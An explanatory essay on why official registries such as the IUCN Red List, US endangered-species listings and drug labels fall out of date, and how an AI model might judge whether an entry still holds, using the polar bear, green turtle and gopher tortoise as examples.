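# When an AI model should defer to an official record that may be outdated

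## How official registries work and why they fall behind

A registry is a maintained list in which a recognised body records the status of items such as species, software flaws or medicines. Each entry consists of the body's decision about one item and the date of that decision. Registries are often the best single source on a question, because the people who compile them have more evidence and training than almost anyone who consults them, but they are also often years behind. An AI model that repeats an entry may well leave out its date.

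When a user asks a model how threatened the polar bear is, the usual reference is the Red List of Threatened Species, published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The IUCN Polar Bear Specialist Group's *IUCN Redlist*, a page where the responsible scientists keep the species' listing history, lists the bear as Vulnerable and dates the latest assessment to 2015. The answer "Vulnerable" therefore rests on data and projections that are eleven years old. It may still be right, since the bear has held that category in most years since 1982. The model could give the category alone, give it with a warning about its age, or look for newer evidence and perhaps answer differently. Knowing how the bear came to be listed as Vulnerable helps the model choose sensibly.

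### How a species gets its category

The Red List has nine categories. Seven of them form a scale of rising risk: Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. "Threatened" covers Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Assessors label a species Data Deficient when they have too little information to judge its risk. Species that have not been assessed are Not Evaluated. IUCN has assessed fewer than one in ten of the roughly two million described species, according to NECCA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a copy of IUCN's text on the website of Greece's environment agency.

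Assessors choose a category by comparing what they know of a species with numerical thresholds under five criteria. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, in *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026), a review by scientists who work on the list, set out what each one measures:

- Criterion A is about how far a population has shrunk, or will probably shrink, over a period that assessors scale to the length of the species' generations.
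- Criterion B is about a small geographic range, together with signs of trouble such as continuing decline, extreme fluctuation or severe fragmentation.
- Criterion C is about a population that is small and also declining.
- Criterion D is about a population that is very small, or a range so restricted that a single threat could quickly drive the species extinct.
- Criterion E is about the probability of extinction, which assessors calculate with a quantitative model.

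A species has to meet only one of these criteria. If it meets several that give different categories, assessors use the category with the highest risk. They don't need a population count, because criterion B, the most widely used, uses maps and habitat trends.

The specialist group assessed the polar bear under criterion A by projecting its numbers three generations ahead in six scenarios for how the population responds to the loss of sea ice. The median probability of a fall greater than 30 per cent, the threshold for Vulnerable, was about 0.71, but the probability ranged from 0.20 to 0.95 across the scenarios. The median probability of a fall greater than 50 per cent, the threshold for Endangered, was about 0.07. The group therefore chose Vulnerable, but the category alone doesn't show how much the results varied across the scenarios.

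There is decent evidence that the assessment method works. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a test in which assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using only data from before the extinction. The assessors put the species that had gone extinct in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, although individual assessors often interpreted the same evidence differently. Akçakaya and colleagues use this and other tests to defend the list's estimates of extinction risk at the time of assessment, but the tests don't show whether an entry is still accurate today.

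Under IUCN's (2016) rules of procedure, contributors supply the data and assessors apply the criteria. At least one named reviewer who took no part in the assessment must then agree with the result. Volunteer specialist groups are responsible for most groups of species, and BirdLife International, a conservation organisation, is responsible for all birds. The Red List Unit, a small central staff, makes the final checks and publishes accepted assessments in batches a few times a year. Anyone who knows a species well can submit an assessment, and people can petition against listings they disagree with.

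### The ten-year rule

Under the same rules, the coordinator of each group should have every species reassessed at least once every ten years, and preferably every five, though IUCN qualifies both targets with "resources permitting". All assessments still "become officially out of date after ten years", according to NECCA's *Assessment process*, another Greek copy of IUCN guidance, and the Red List website marks entries of that age "needs updating".

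The tag is based only on an entry's age. An eleven-year-old entry gets it even if nothing about the species has changed, while a two-year-old entry for a frog whose only forest burned down last summer does not. An entry is outdated, rather than just old, if the registry's own rules, applied to today's evidence, would no longer produce it. An unknown share of the tagged entries are outdated in this sense.

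The share of IUCN Red List assessments that are more than ten years old is growing. Di Marco (2022), in *Reptile research shows new avenues and old challenges for extinction risk modelling*, put it at about 20 per cent, when the list covered over 140,000 species. By 2024 it was 26 per cent of about 160,000, according to *One-fourth of IUCN Red List species assessments are out of date*, an article by a Red List practitioner at the conservation organisation Re:wild. The newest figure, from Madhavapeddy (2026) and four co-authors in November, is over 30 per cent. Akçakaya and colleagues count 172,620 assessed species as of 2025.

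Multiplying shares by totals gives roughly 28,000 old entries in 2022, 42,000 in 2024 and at least 52,000 now. These estimates are rough because the inputs are round numbers, but the trend is clear. The number of old entries nearly doubled while the list grew by about a quarter.

The IUCN Red List falls behind partly because it keeps growing, and each new entry is due for reassessment after ten years. The list covered 79,837 species in 2015, according to an IUCN release on the polar bear's assessment carried by Arctic Portal. It now covers 172,620, so keeping every entry under ten years old would mean reassessing about 17,000 species a year, in addition to assessing new ones.

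### Three causes of lag

Lag is the time between a change in the facts, or in what people know about them, and the update to the entry. IUCN assessors, for example, record a change in a species' category as "genuine" if the species' situation has improved or worsened, and as "non-genuine" if the cause is something else, such as new information, a revised taxonomy or an earlier mistake.

New information can take years to reach an entry. The guarajuba, a Brazilian tree, was listed as Extinct in the Wild on the Red List in 1998. Staff of the Rio de Janeiro Botanical Garden came across several living specimens in 2015, but the entry didn't change to Endangered until 2021, according to Discover Wildlife's *The IUCN Red List*. For those six years, anyone who repeated the official status was making a claim that botanists in Rio knew was false.

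The most obvious cause of lag is a shortage of people. Craig Hilton-Taylor, who heads the Red List Unit, told Discover Wildlife that about 25,000 experts contribute, but Akçakaya and colleagues describe them as largely unpaid and the central unit as "small and overstretched". Money is also easier to raise for first assessments than for reassessments. In its guidance (NECCA's copy), IUCN acknowledges that projects to assess large groups for the first time have raised substantial funds, but it expects resources for reassessment to be "extremely constrained".

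Assessing a large group of species takes many years. The first complete assessment of the world's reptiles, some 10,000 species, took 15 years and nearly 50 workshops, by Di Marco's account. An entry is officially current for only ten years, so the earliest work could have become outdated before the last results came out. Birds are the best-covered group, with a dedicated institution and large numbers of birdwatchers supporting the work. Even so, the latest full round, which IUCN announced in October 2025, took thousands of experts nine years.

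IUCN's guidance gives the highest priority to reassessing species that are threatened or Near Threatened, and any others for which new information suggests a different category. Least Concern species that are far from every threshold come last. This is a sensible use of limited time, and it means that many entries are old because nobody expected them to change.

AI may relieve some of the shortage, though people still have to survey species in the field. Madhavapeddy and co-authors gave AI agents 101 questions from the official exam for Red List assessors, which has a pass mark of 75 per cent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, averaged 96 per cent. The researchers treat the exam as a minimum standard and suggest using such agents to check draft assessments for quality and consistency.

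Review procedures add further delay. According to the guidance in the Global Tree Specialist Group's *Global Tree Assessment* (2026), a reassessment goes through the whole review again even if the category stays the same. Reviewers normally get three months. The finished assessment then joins a queue, and if the Red List Unit hasn't checked it by the time an update closes, it waits for the next one. Uncontroversial plants and fungi can get through the process in a few weeks. The white rhinoceros assessment took from 2014 to 2020 because the assessors had to gather data from across Africa and agree on a method. Hilton-Taylor attributes the difference to charismatic species having more data and more controversy. Entries for famous animals, which users presumably ask about most, can therefore be among the slowest to update.

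The remaining cause of delay is deliberate. IUCN moves a species to a lower category of threat only after it has met none of the criteria for the higher one for at least five years, to avoid announcing a recovery that then reverses. There is no such wait for a species whose risk has risen.

According to the tree specialists' guidance, the five years run from the year when the species first qualified for the lower category, regardless of when the previous assessment came out. Discover Wildlife's description of the rule as a five-year pause in the process is therefore a little misleading. Suppose a whale population climbs past the threshold for Endangered in 2018 and assessors return to it in 2026. If surveys can date the recovery, the species can move down at once, because eight years have passed. Otherwise, the five years start with the reassessment, and the whale stays Endangered until at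 least 2031. The rule covers only genuine changes, so it did not apply to the guarajuba.

During the five years, the entry is correct by IUCN's rules and so is not outdated in the sense defined above, even though the animal already meets the conditions for a lower category.

Of the three causes, the shortage of people probably matters most. The five-year rule affects only improvements, which are the minority. Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) analysed Red List data in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* and found that six times more species had deteriorated than improved. Procedure can be quick where there are people to carry it out, and much of the wait in the queue is due to understaffing.

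### Two other registries

The US National Vulnerability Database has the same problem as the Red List, too much work for too few people. It takes the public list of known software flaws and adds details to each, such as a severity score and the products affected. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, sharply cut back this work in February 2024, and unanalysed flaws piled up. Staff later returned to their former pace, but NIST reported in March 2025 that submissions had risen 32 per cent during 2024 and that the backlog was still growing. The following month it began to mark flaws from before 2018 as "deferred", meaning that it no longer planned to prioritise updates to them. Users can see when a flaw hasn't been analysed because the score is missing, whereas an old Red List category looks complete.

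US drug labels fall behind more because of incentives. A label sets out a medicine's uses, doses and risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, but the manufacturer is largely responsible for keeping it current. Once cheap generic copies are on the market, the original maker has little to gain from applying to add a new use, and the makers of the copies must generally match the original label. Doctors can prescribe an old drug for years in well-supported ways that its label omits. The FDA's Project Renewal tries to update such labels for cancer drugs. Its first revised label, in December 2022, was for capecitabine, a chemotherapy drug the agency first approved in 1998.

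### How a model meets an entry

An entry can reach an AI model by three routes, and each can bring a different version. The Red List's latest update, for example, moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable and the Arabian oryx from Vulnerable to Near Threatened, as Nitnaware (2026) reported on 3 December in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*.

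One way a model can pick up an outdated category is through its training data, which stop at a cutoff date. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 will have learned that the sei whale is "Endangered" and nothing about the later change. Even a cutoff shortly after the update might not help much, because a model learns more readily what its training text repeats. Years of articles, encyclopedia pages and school worksheets give the old category, while only a few days of news give the new one.

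A model can also get a species' category from a retrieved source, a document that it looks up or receives while it answers. If a search finds Nitnaware's report, or Euronews' *Conservation works* (2026) from the day after, the model has the current category. An older page would give it the previous category, perhaps with little sign of the page's age. The count of assessed species shows how easily this happens. Discover Wildlife's article, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, gives the total as 150,388. Simkins and colleagues cite the same figure from a 2023 version of the list, and it is about 22,000 below the 2025 total. The Greek copy of IUCN's questions and answers gives "more than 150,300". Simkins and colleagues had a good reason to use an old version, since a study of 67,217 species has to fix its data before the analysis starts. But a model that took their 2025 publication date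 as the date of the data would be wrong by two years.

The user is the third route. People quote entries from this week's news, a textbook or a zoo sign, and they seldom mention the year. Suppose a user writes that the sei whale is Vulnerable, but the model remembers it as Endangered. This is a knowledge conflict, a disagreement among a model's memory, its retrieved sources and what the user says. Here the user is right, and a model that relied on its memory would replace a true statement with an outdated one. Now suppose the model has retrieved the new category, Vulnerable, and the user quotes a zoo sign that says Endangered. In this case the user is out of date. The model can't distinguish these cases by the category names alone, but it can by the assessment dates, if it has them.

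## Is the question about the listing or about the world?

A model should first work out whether the user is asking about the registry or about the thing it describes. "Does IUCN list the green turtle as Endangered?" is a question about the Red List, so the entry settles it even if the assessors made a mistake. If the user asks "Is the green turtle in danger of extinction?", the entry is only evidence, though usually very good evidence. Critics who disputed IUCN's decision to list the long-tailed macaque as Endangered were arguing about the state of the species and didn't deny that the listing existed.

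What people actually type is more like "Is the green turtle endangered?", which could mean either.

### How a listing can create a fact

The philosopher John Searle's account of institutional facts (developed most fully in *The Construction of Social Reality*, 1995) explains why a registry can settle one question and not the other. A brute fact, such as that there is snow on Mount Everest, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. An institutional fact exists only because people collectively accept a rule, which Searle writes as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of printed paper (X) counts as a five-dollar note (Y) in the United States (C).

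Legal listings work the same way. The US Endangered Species Act protects species that the government has put on official lists. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the fisheries service's rules for threatened species "apply only to the threatened species enumerated" in one table. A name in that table (X) counts as a threatened species (Y) under the Act (C). These rules protect a turtle in the table even if it is abundant, but not a rare turtle missing from it.

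In a 1976 paper on speech acts, Searle pointed out that some official pronouncements both make a factual claim and create a status. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out claims to have seen the ball arrive first. The call also makes the runner out in the game, even if the umpire was mistaken. Searle argued that disputes about the facts have to end somewhere, so institutions give certain people the authority to end them.

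### What deference means for each kind of entry

Some entries create a legal status rather than report an existing one. A British company comes into existence on the date in its certificate of incorporation, so the registrar has no earlier status to record wrongly. A model should defer completely to an entry like this. It can still make a mistake by using an old copy of the register, but outside evidence about the business has no bearing on whether the company legally exists.

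Other entries only report evidence, and the Red List is the main example. Jon Paul Rodríguez, who chairs IUCN's Species Survival Commission, compared it to a thermometer in a CNN interview carried by RNZ (*Arctic seals face extinction and birds in decline globally*, 2025). A thermometer's reading doesn't determine whether the patient has a fever. Deferring to a Red List category therefore means trusting that the assessors' judgement is still the best estimate available, and good enough evidence can outweigh that trust.

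Before a species is listed under the US Endangered Species Act, government biologists have to judge from the best available data whether it is in danger. The listing then puts legal protections into force. A model should defer fully to the listing on whether those protections apply, but on whether the species is in danger, it should treat the listing as an expert opinion from the time of the decision, which may no longer be correct.

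The appendices of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, are also of this mixed kind. Member governments use biological and trade criteria to vote on which species to include, and the result binds them. Only governments can propose a species, so a species' absence from the appendices is weak evidence that trade isn't harming it.

These kinds apply to individual statements, so one registry can hold statements of several kinds. The British company register also names each company's directors, but this part of the register only reports who they are. A director who resigned last week is no longer a director, whether or not the company has told the registrar. A statement's kind can also depend on how it is used. Akçakaya and colleagues describe governments using Red List data to help decide which species to protect by law, and donors using them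 to decide what to fund. If a loan agreement forbids the borrower to build on the habitat of any species listed as Endangered, the Red List entry determines what the borrower may do, even though IUCN meant it only as a measurement.

### The green turtle's several statuses

In October 2025 IUCN moved the green turtle from Endangered to Least Concern. The worldwide population had grown by about 28 per cent since the 1970s, according to IUCN's press release announcing the change, *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). The same round of work also produced the species' first set of separate categories for regional subpopulations, covering 11 of them. In *The Conservation Status of Green Turtle Populations Worldwide*, Rguez-Baron, Allen and colleagues explain that earlier assessments, which covered only the whole species, could hide serious regional declines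 behind gains elsewhere.

The US Act also divides green turtles into 11 populations. A 2016 rule replaced the original 1978 listing and classed three of the populations as endangered and eight as threatened, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Listing Green Sea Turtles Under the Endangered Species Act*. The endangered populations are those of the Mediterranean, the Central West Pacific and the Central South Pacific (Federal Register, *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants*, 2016). IUCN's change of category did not change this rule. In February 2026 the regulations still listed Hawaii's turtles as threatened, according to a copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reposts US trade rules.

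CITES makes no regional distinctions here. It has all sea turtles in Appendix I, which generally bans international trade for commercial purposes.

| Green turtle population | Red List category (year) | Status under the US Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whole species | Least Concern (2025) | No single status |
| North Atlantic, including Florida | Least Concern (2025) | Threatened |
| Central North Pacific (Hawaii) | Least Concern (2019) | Threatened |
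| East Pacific | Vulnerable (2023) | Threatened |
| Mediterranean | Near Threatened (2024) | Endangered |
| Central West Pacific, including Guam | Near Threatened (2023) | Endangered |
| Central South Pacific, including American Samoa | Endangered (2023) | Endangered |

"Is the green turtle endangered?" has several correct official answers. It is "no" for the species as a whole on the Red List, "yes" for Guam under US law, and "no, but threatened" for Florida under the same law. The two systems also define "threatened" differently. On the Red List it includes Endangered species, while under US law it is a separate, lower status for species likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. A model that takes "threatened" from one system and explains it with the other's definition will get the level of risk wrong.

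The two systems can differ without either being out of date, as they do for Hawaii's green sea turtles. IUCN assessed these turtles as Least Concern in August 2018, according to IUCN's *Chelonia mydas (Hawaiian subpopulation)* (2019). Three years earlier, US agencies had rejected a petition to take them off the threatened list, citing the small, narrowly distributed nesting population and the threats from climate change and rising seas, as reported in Civil Beat's *Feds Keep Protections for Hawaii Green Sea Turtles* (2015). Most of these turtles nest on low islets at one remote atoll. A growing population can fall outside the Red List's thresholds for threatened species even when officials reasonably expect it to be in danger once the islets erode. Rguez-Baron and colleagues, who are among the scientists behind the Red List assessments, describe the nesting sites as highly vulnerable. They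 add that the population may have begun to decline and that its Least Concern category needs to be reviewed.

The Mediterranean listing looks more like an outdated record. Nesting there has grown by 270 per cent over about 30 years, and the US status dates from 2016. The Act requires a review every five years, but according to the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025), the fisheries service had carried out none for green turtles since the 2016 rule. The council, which helps to manage fisheries around Hawaii and the US Pacific territories, has an interest in the matter because it wants islanders to be able to harvest turtles again. If it is right about the missing reviews, the US listings are weaker evidence about turtles than they were ten years ago, though they still have full legal force.

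### How far the law trails the science

A legal status changes only when officials act. The economist Eyal Frank and the ecologist David Wilcove measured how long that can take in a 2019 study in *Science*. For 958 species that the Red List identified as endangered by international trade, they compared the timing of that identification with the timing of protection under CITES.

Of the 958 species, 62 per cent were on the Red List before CITES protected them or still had no CITES protection, according to *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019), a summary from Princeton, Wilcove's university. Species in this group had waited up to 19 years for protection, or were still waiting after up to 24. These are maximum waits, so they don't support the summary's subheading, which says that two-thirds of species wait around two decades or more. In all, 28 per cent of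 the species had no CITES protection. But CITES had protected 36 per cent before they appeared on the Red List, perhaps because governments had information that IUCN lacked or because IUCN was short of staff. A model therefore can't assume that the scientific list is always ahead of the legal one.

Frank and Wilcove treated the 271 unprotected species as a backlog. Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Don't overlook CITES criteria*, objected that many may not belong in CITES. A species can be threatened and traded without trade being a major threat to it, and such a species may not meet the treaty's criteria. Several of these critics work for IUCN or the CITES Secretariat and were defending their own institutions' procedures, but the distinction is sound. Some of the gap between the two lists comes from delay and some from their different criteria, and Frank and Wilcove's figures don't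 separate the two.

The delays under the US Act are easier to interpret because the law sets a deadline. *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) examined 1,338 species that received protection between 1973 and 2014. Their median time under review was 12.1 years, while the legal limit is two years when an outside party starts the process. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates, and the government listed more species in years when it had a larger budget for the work. The sample leaves out species still waiting in 2014, so the typical wait was probably longer.

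Later figures show some improvement at first and then a near halt. Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022) found in *Too few, too late* that the US Fish and Wildlife Service took nine years on average to decide petitions due within two, according to Popular Science's *Why the Endangered Species Act is often too little, too late*. That average isn't directly comparable with the earlier median of 12.1 years, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. On 30 November 2026 the service proposed protection for six more species, including Blanding's turtle. The six had waited between 14 and 19 years since the first petitions. By then the government had completed only three listings in nearly two years, against a long-run average of 34 a year, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026). The center sues the government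 over late listings, and Puckett and colleagues found that lawsuits tend to concern species that have already waited longer than most. The six therefore probably waited longer than is typical, though the count of completed listings doesn't depend on which cases the center chose.

These delays affect how a model should answer questions about Blanding's turtle, which the US government has proposed for listing but not yet listed. If a user asks today whether the US Act protects the species, "not yet" is correct. But the missing listing is almost no evidence about whether the turtle is in trouble, and the government's own proposal suggests that it is.

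### Correct entries that people misread

A model can also repeat an accurate, up-to-date category and still mislead if it says the category measures something the assessors didn't assess. Akçakaya and colleagues trace many disputes about the Red List to this kind of misunderstanding. They explain that Least Concern means little concern about extinction in the near future, and that conservationists may still have other concerns about the species.

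A Least Concern listing also doesn't mean that a species has recovered. The criteria for decline cover only the last three generations, so a species that collapsed before then can be Least Concern with a small fraction of its former numbers. IUCN acknowledged in its announcement that the green turtle is still well below its abundance before European colonisation, and four of the 11 subpopulations are still declining. IUCN now has a separate measure for recovery, the Green Status of Species. A species that has vanished from much of its historical range could be Least Concern on the Red List and "depleted" on this measure. A model that says the green turtle has recovered because it is listed as Least Concern has switched from one measure to the other without evidence.

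An improved Red List category also doesn't show that protection can stop, though people read it that way. The category doesn't measure how much a species depends on protection, and IUCN never intended the list to be the only basis for setting priorities. However, until 2022, IUCN's guidance allowed assessors to list a species as Near Threatened because it depended on conservation, even if its extinction risk was otherwise too low for that category. A Near Threatened listing from 2015 may therefore have a different basis from one made in 2025.

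The label open to the worst misreading is "Data Deficient", which a reader can easily take to mean that nobody has found a problem, when it means that nobody could judge the risk. *Lost to blind spot*, an October 2026 article by Dhyani, a researcher who assesses India's chinquapins and stone oaks, two groups of trees in the oak family, reports that 11 of the 29 species on the Red List have this label. The article cites research suggesting that over half of all Data Deficient species are probably threatened, whereas of all the species IUCN has assessed, it classes about 28 per cent as threatened. If that research is right, a Data Deficient species is more likely to be threatened than an average species on the list, and a reader who assumes it is safe will probably be wrong.

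A missing entry is even weaker evidence of a species' status. Dhyani discusses *Castanopsis pathakii*, a tree that a botanist collected once, from a hillside, and described in 2019. Nobody has gone back to look for it. Dhyani and a colleague have proposed the category Critically Endangered, but the tree has no Red List entry. A model that finds no entry should report that IUCN hasn't published an assessment, and it shouldn't count the tree as not threatened.

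### Answering an ambiguous question

The user's wording often shows which question they mean. "Listed", "protected" and "permit" suggest a question about official status, while "dying out" and "how many are left" suggest one about how the animals are doing. When the wording is ambiguous, the model should check whether the two readings lead to different answers. IUCN and the US government both class American Samoa's green turtle population as endangered, so one sentence can answer both questions.

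If the answers differ, the model can usually give both in less time than it would take to ask which one the user wants. For the green turtle it might write: "IUCN has rated the species Least Concern worldwide since October 2025, though some regional populations are still threatened. US law continues to protect it as threatened or endangered, depending on the population." A child writing a school report can use the first sentence, and the second alerts someone planning a beach development in Florida to the legal protection. The model doesn't need to list all 11 subpopulations. It should cite the law that applies where the user seems to be, and leave out the US Act if the user is in Kenya.

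The model should add a sentence on the second reading only when it would change what the user believes or does. Answering both readings for every species would bury simple answers under qualifications.

Asking first makes sense when the user is about to act and the model lacks a fact that decides the answer. Suppose someone writes that green turtles aren't endangered any more and asks how to prepare one for a family celebration. In Hawaii or Guam, taking the turtle would be illegal. The ban dates from 1978, and the fishery council is still looking for ways to restore a traditional harvest, according to Maui Now's *Recovering Green Sea Turtles prompt new dialogue on culture and sustainability*. Removing the turtles from the US Act wouldn't be enough to allow a harvest, because the United States has also agreed to prohibit it under a treaty with other countries in the Americas. The meal might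 be lawful in Nicaragua or the Turks and Caicos Islands, which the council says allow some harvest of sea turtles. The user is right about the Red List in all of these places, but a Least Concern rating doesn't make the harvest legal. The model should explain this in the same message that asks where the user is.

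## Estimating whether an entry is out of date

When a user is asking about the species rather than the listing, the model needs to know roughly how likely the entry is to be outdated. It can estimate this from the entry's age and the rate at which entries of its kind become outdated.

### Which date counts

An entry's age is the time since its assessment, because that is when assessors last judged the evidence. The other dates a model might see are usually later. Specialists drafted an assessment of the desert tortoise at a workshop in 2010 and updated it in 2011, according to *Gopherus agassizii* (2021), a page from the US Geological Survey. The page is dated July 2021. A model that used this date for the evidence would underestimate the assessment's age by ten years, and a model that used the retrieval date would treat every entry as new.

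The publication date is a closer guide, but finished assessments can wait a long time to be published. *Turtles in Trouble* (IUCN Tortoise and Freshwater Turtle Specialist Group, 2025) includes some species whose new assessments are still "in press" and others whose categories are only provisional. A model that finds one of these unpublished categories should take it seriously. *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* (Sayer, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) used 1,577 fish assessments that had passed outside review but not the Red List Unit's final check. IUCN has since published 1,370 of them, and only seven changed category at that check.

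### A constant yearly risk

The simplest model gives every entry the same small chance, r, of ceasing to hold in any given year, however old it is. The chance that an entry still holds after t years is then exp(−rt), and the chance that it is outdated is the remainder:

1 − exp(−rt)

If r were 2 per cent, rt would be 0.2 after 10 years, and the chance that the entry is outdated would be 18 per cent. After 30 years, rt would be 0.6 and the chance would be 45 per cent. Multiplying the rate by the years would give 20 and 60 per cent, which is too high because it keeps counting entries already out of date. Conservation researchers use the same formula for extinction. *Frugivore-fruit size relationships between palms and mammals*, for example, uses it to turn an extinction rate for each Red List category into the probability that a species dies out within a century.

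### A rate from published reassessments

Lin, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN*, report that about 1 per cent of assessed species changed category each year from 2007 to 2024. If r is 1 per cent, the chance that an entry is outdated is about 10 per cent after 10 years and 26 per cent after 30.

The true rate is probably higher than 1 per cent. That figure is a share of all assessed species, including the many that have never been reassessed, and a species' category can change only when someone reassesses it. BirdLife has assessed all birds eight times, but according to Simkins and colleagues, the only other animal groups to have been completely reassessed are mammals, amphibians and warm-water reef-building corals.

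Genuine changes, which reflect a real improvement or decline, give some idea of how much this matters. Lin and colleagues found at least one genuine change in 1,511 of 163,040 species, or about 0.05 per cent a year. Simkins and colleagues looked only at amphibians, birds and mammals. Of roughly 23,100 species, 1,421 ended up in a different category for genuine reasons between 1980 and 2024, or about 0.14 per cent a year, nearly three times the rate for the whole list.

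If the same factor applied to changes of every kind, r would be nearer 3 per cent than 1. It may not, since biologists watch birds and mammals much more closely than they do most plants and insects. A range of 1 to 3 per cent seems reasonable for the Red List as a whole, so the illustrative 2 per cent is a fair middle guess.

| Yearly rate r | Outdated after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
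|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 59% |

The polar bear's entry is eleven years old, so at these rates it has a 10 to 28 per cent chance of being outdated, before the model looks at any newer survey.

### Real changes and revisions

Most category changes are revisions that don't reflect a real change in the species' situation. In Lin and colleagues' data, only 5 to 33 per cent of each year's changes were genuine. Butchart, Stattersfield and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring Global Trends in the Status of Biodiversity*, found the same pattern for birds between 1988 and 2004, and Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues (2023), in *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*, found it for amphibians between the global assessments of 2004 and 2022. *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* describes this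 pattern as usual on the Red List.

Scientists who study trends remove these revisions by "backcasting". They replace each old category with the one the species would have received if assessors had known then what they know now. Suppose assessors listed a frog as Endangered in 2004 because it was known from only one valley, then moved it to Least Concern after surveyors found it in twenty. Backcasting changes the 2004 category to Least Concern too, so the move doesn't count as a recovery.

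This is the right way to measure whether amphibians are declining, but it gives the wrong r for judging an entry. A user who asks about the frog today and hears "Endangered" gets a wrong answer, even though the frog's situation never changed. The error could be large. *Matrix condition mediates the effects of habitat fragmentation on species extinction risk* reports that 302 of 4,426 land mammals, or 6.8 per cent, changed category between 1996 and 2020, which is about 0.3 per cent a year. That is close to the published rates for genuine changes alone. At 0.3 per cent a year, a 30-year-old entry would have only a 9 per cent chance of being outdated.

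A model that knows only that an entry is old shouldn't tell the user that the species is probably worse off now. Genuine changes are mostly for the worse, but most changes are revisions, which can be in either direction.

New information is especially likely to change a Data Deficient entry. Between the two amphibian assessments, the share of species with that label fell from 22.5 to 11.3 per cent as researchers learned more about them.

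Taxonomic changes can also leave an entry describing a species that biologists no longer recognise. The 2004 amphibian assessment covered 5,743 species. By 2022, taxonomists had merged 191 of them into other species, rejected 24 as invalid and found that three were hybrids. Taxonomists have also split the desert tortoise into three species, and the 2011 assessment rated only the Mojave Desert species, *Gopherus agassizii*, as Critically Endangered. An older entry for "the desert tortoise" covers all three, and a user in Arizona may well be asking about one of the other two.

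### Where a constant rate fails

Species in some categories change category much more often than species in others. In Simkins and colleagues' counts, about 3 per cent of the amphibians, birds and mammals that started as Least Concern had genuinely changed category by 2024, compared with about 15 per cent of those that started as Near Threatened and 14 per cent that started as Vulnerable. This makes sense, because a common and widespread species must decline a lot before it crosses a threshold. A model should therefore assume a lower r for Least Concern entries than for entries in the middle of the scale.

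Using one average rate for a mixed group also exaggerates the risk that very old entries are outdated. Suppose half of all entries never change and the other half go out of date at 4 per cent a year, which gives an average of 2 per cent. After 30 years, 35 per cent of entries would be outdated, rather than the 45 per cent that the simple formula gives. The real list probably follows this pattern to some extent, since Least Concern species change category much less often than Near Threatened or Vulnerable ones.

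Threats also vary over time and between places. Luedtke and colleagues counted 482 amphibian species whose status worsened between 1980 and 2004, and 306 between 2004 and 2022. That is about 20 species a year in the first period and 17 in the second, so a constant rate fits amphibians as a whole fairly well, though it fits particular frogs badly. Disease, mainly from a chytrid fungus, was the main cause of 58 per cent of the declines in the first period but only 23 per cent in the second, while climate change rose from 1 to 39 per cent. An entry for a mountain stream frog in Central America could have gone out of date within a few years when the fungus arrived, while an equally old entry from New Guinea, which the fungus has not yet reached, could still be sound. If a model knows that a new disease, dam or fire has hit a species' range since the assessment, that is better evidence about whether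 the entry is out of date than the average rate is.

Entries can also go out of date because the rules change. IUCN published its current criteria in 2001 and has since updated the guidelines for applying them 16 times, according to Akçakaya and colleagues. Entries assessed in the 1990s used earlier criteria, and some would change if reassessed today even if the species and the evidence were the same.

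### Comparing old and recent assessments

One appealing but possibly misleading way to estimate drift is to check whether recent assessments put more species in the threatened categories than old ones do. Sayer and colleagues made this comparison for three freshwater groups, and Cox, Young and colleagues (2022) made it for reptiles in *A global reptile assessment highlights shared conservation needs of tetrapods*.

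| Group | Threatened, older assessments | Threatened, recent assessments | Recent set begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonflies and damselflies | 12% | 17% | 2013 |
| Freshwater crabs, crayfish and shrimps | 29% | 42% | 2013 |
| Freshwater fish | 27% | 26% | 2013 |
| Reptiles | 23.0% | 20.7% | 2011 |

The older and recent columns of the table describe different species, so the differences between them are not evidence that dragonflies and crustaceans are getting worse, fish are holding steady and reptiles are recovering. Sayer and colleagues point out that the later dragonfly and crustacean assessments may have concentrated on the tropical Americas and Asia, where species tend to have smaller ranges and so more often meet the criteria for a threatened category. The recent crustacean figure is also based on only 163 species, because 94 per cent of the group's assessments date from before 2013.

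For reptiles, Cox and colleagues attribute most of the difference to turtles and crocodiles, which are far more threatened than lizards and snakes and more often have old assessments. In their data, turtles make up about 8 per cent of the older set and under 3 per cent of the recent one. About 20 per cent of lizard and snake species are threatened, compared with 58 per cent of turtle species. Turtles alone would account for about two percentage points of the 2.3-point gap.

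Both teams still think their old assessments understate today's risk. They base this on the general decline of biodiversity, which is a reasonable argument but doesn't come from the comparison. To measure drift, researchers have to follow the same species from one assessment to the next, as the studies behind the estimates of r do.

### The gopher tortoise

In July 2026 IUCN moved the gopher tortoise, a species of the south-eastern United States, up two categories from Vulnerable to Critically Endangered. The previous assessment dated from 1996, according to *International Assessment Finds Gopher Tortoise Is Critically Endangered* (2026), a Center for Biological Diversity press release that quotes two of the assessors. The Turtle Survival Alliance's species page, *Gopher Tortoise*, gives the same year.

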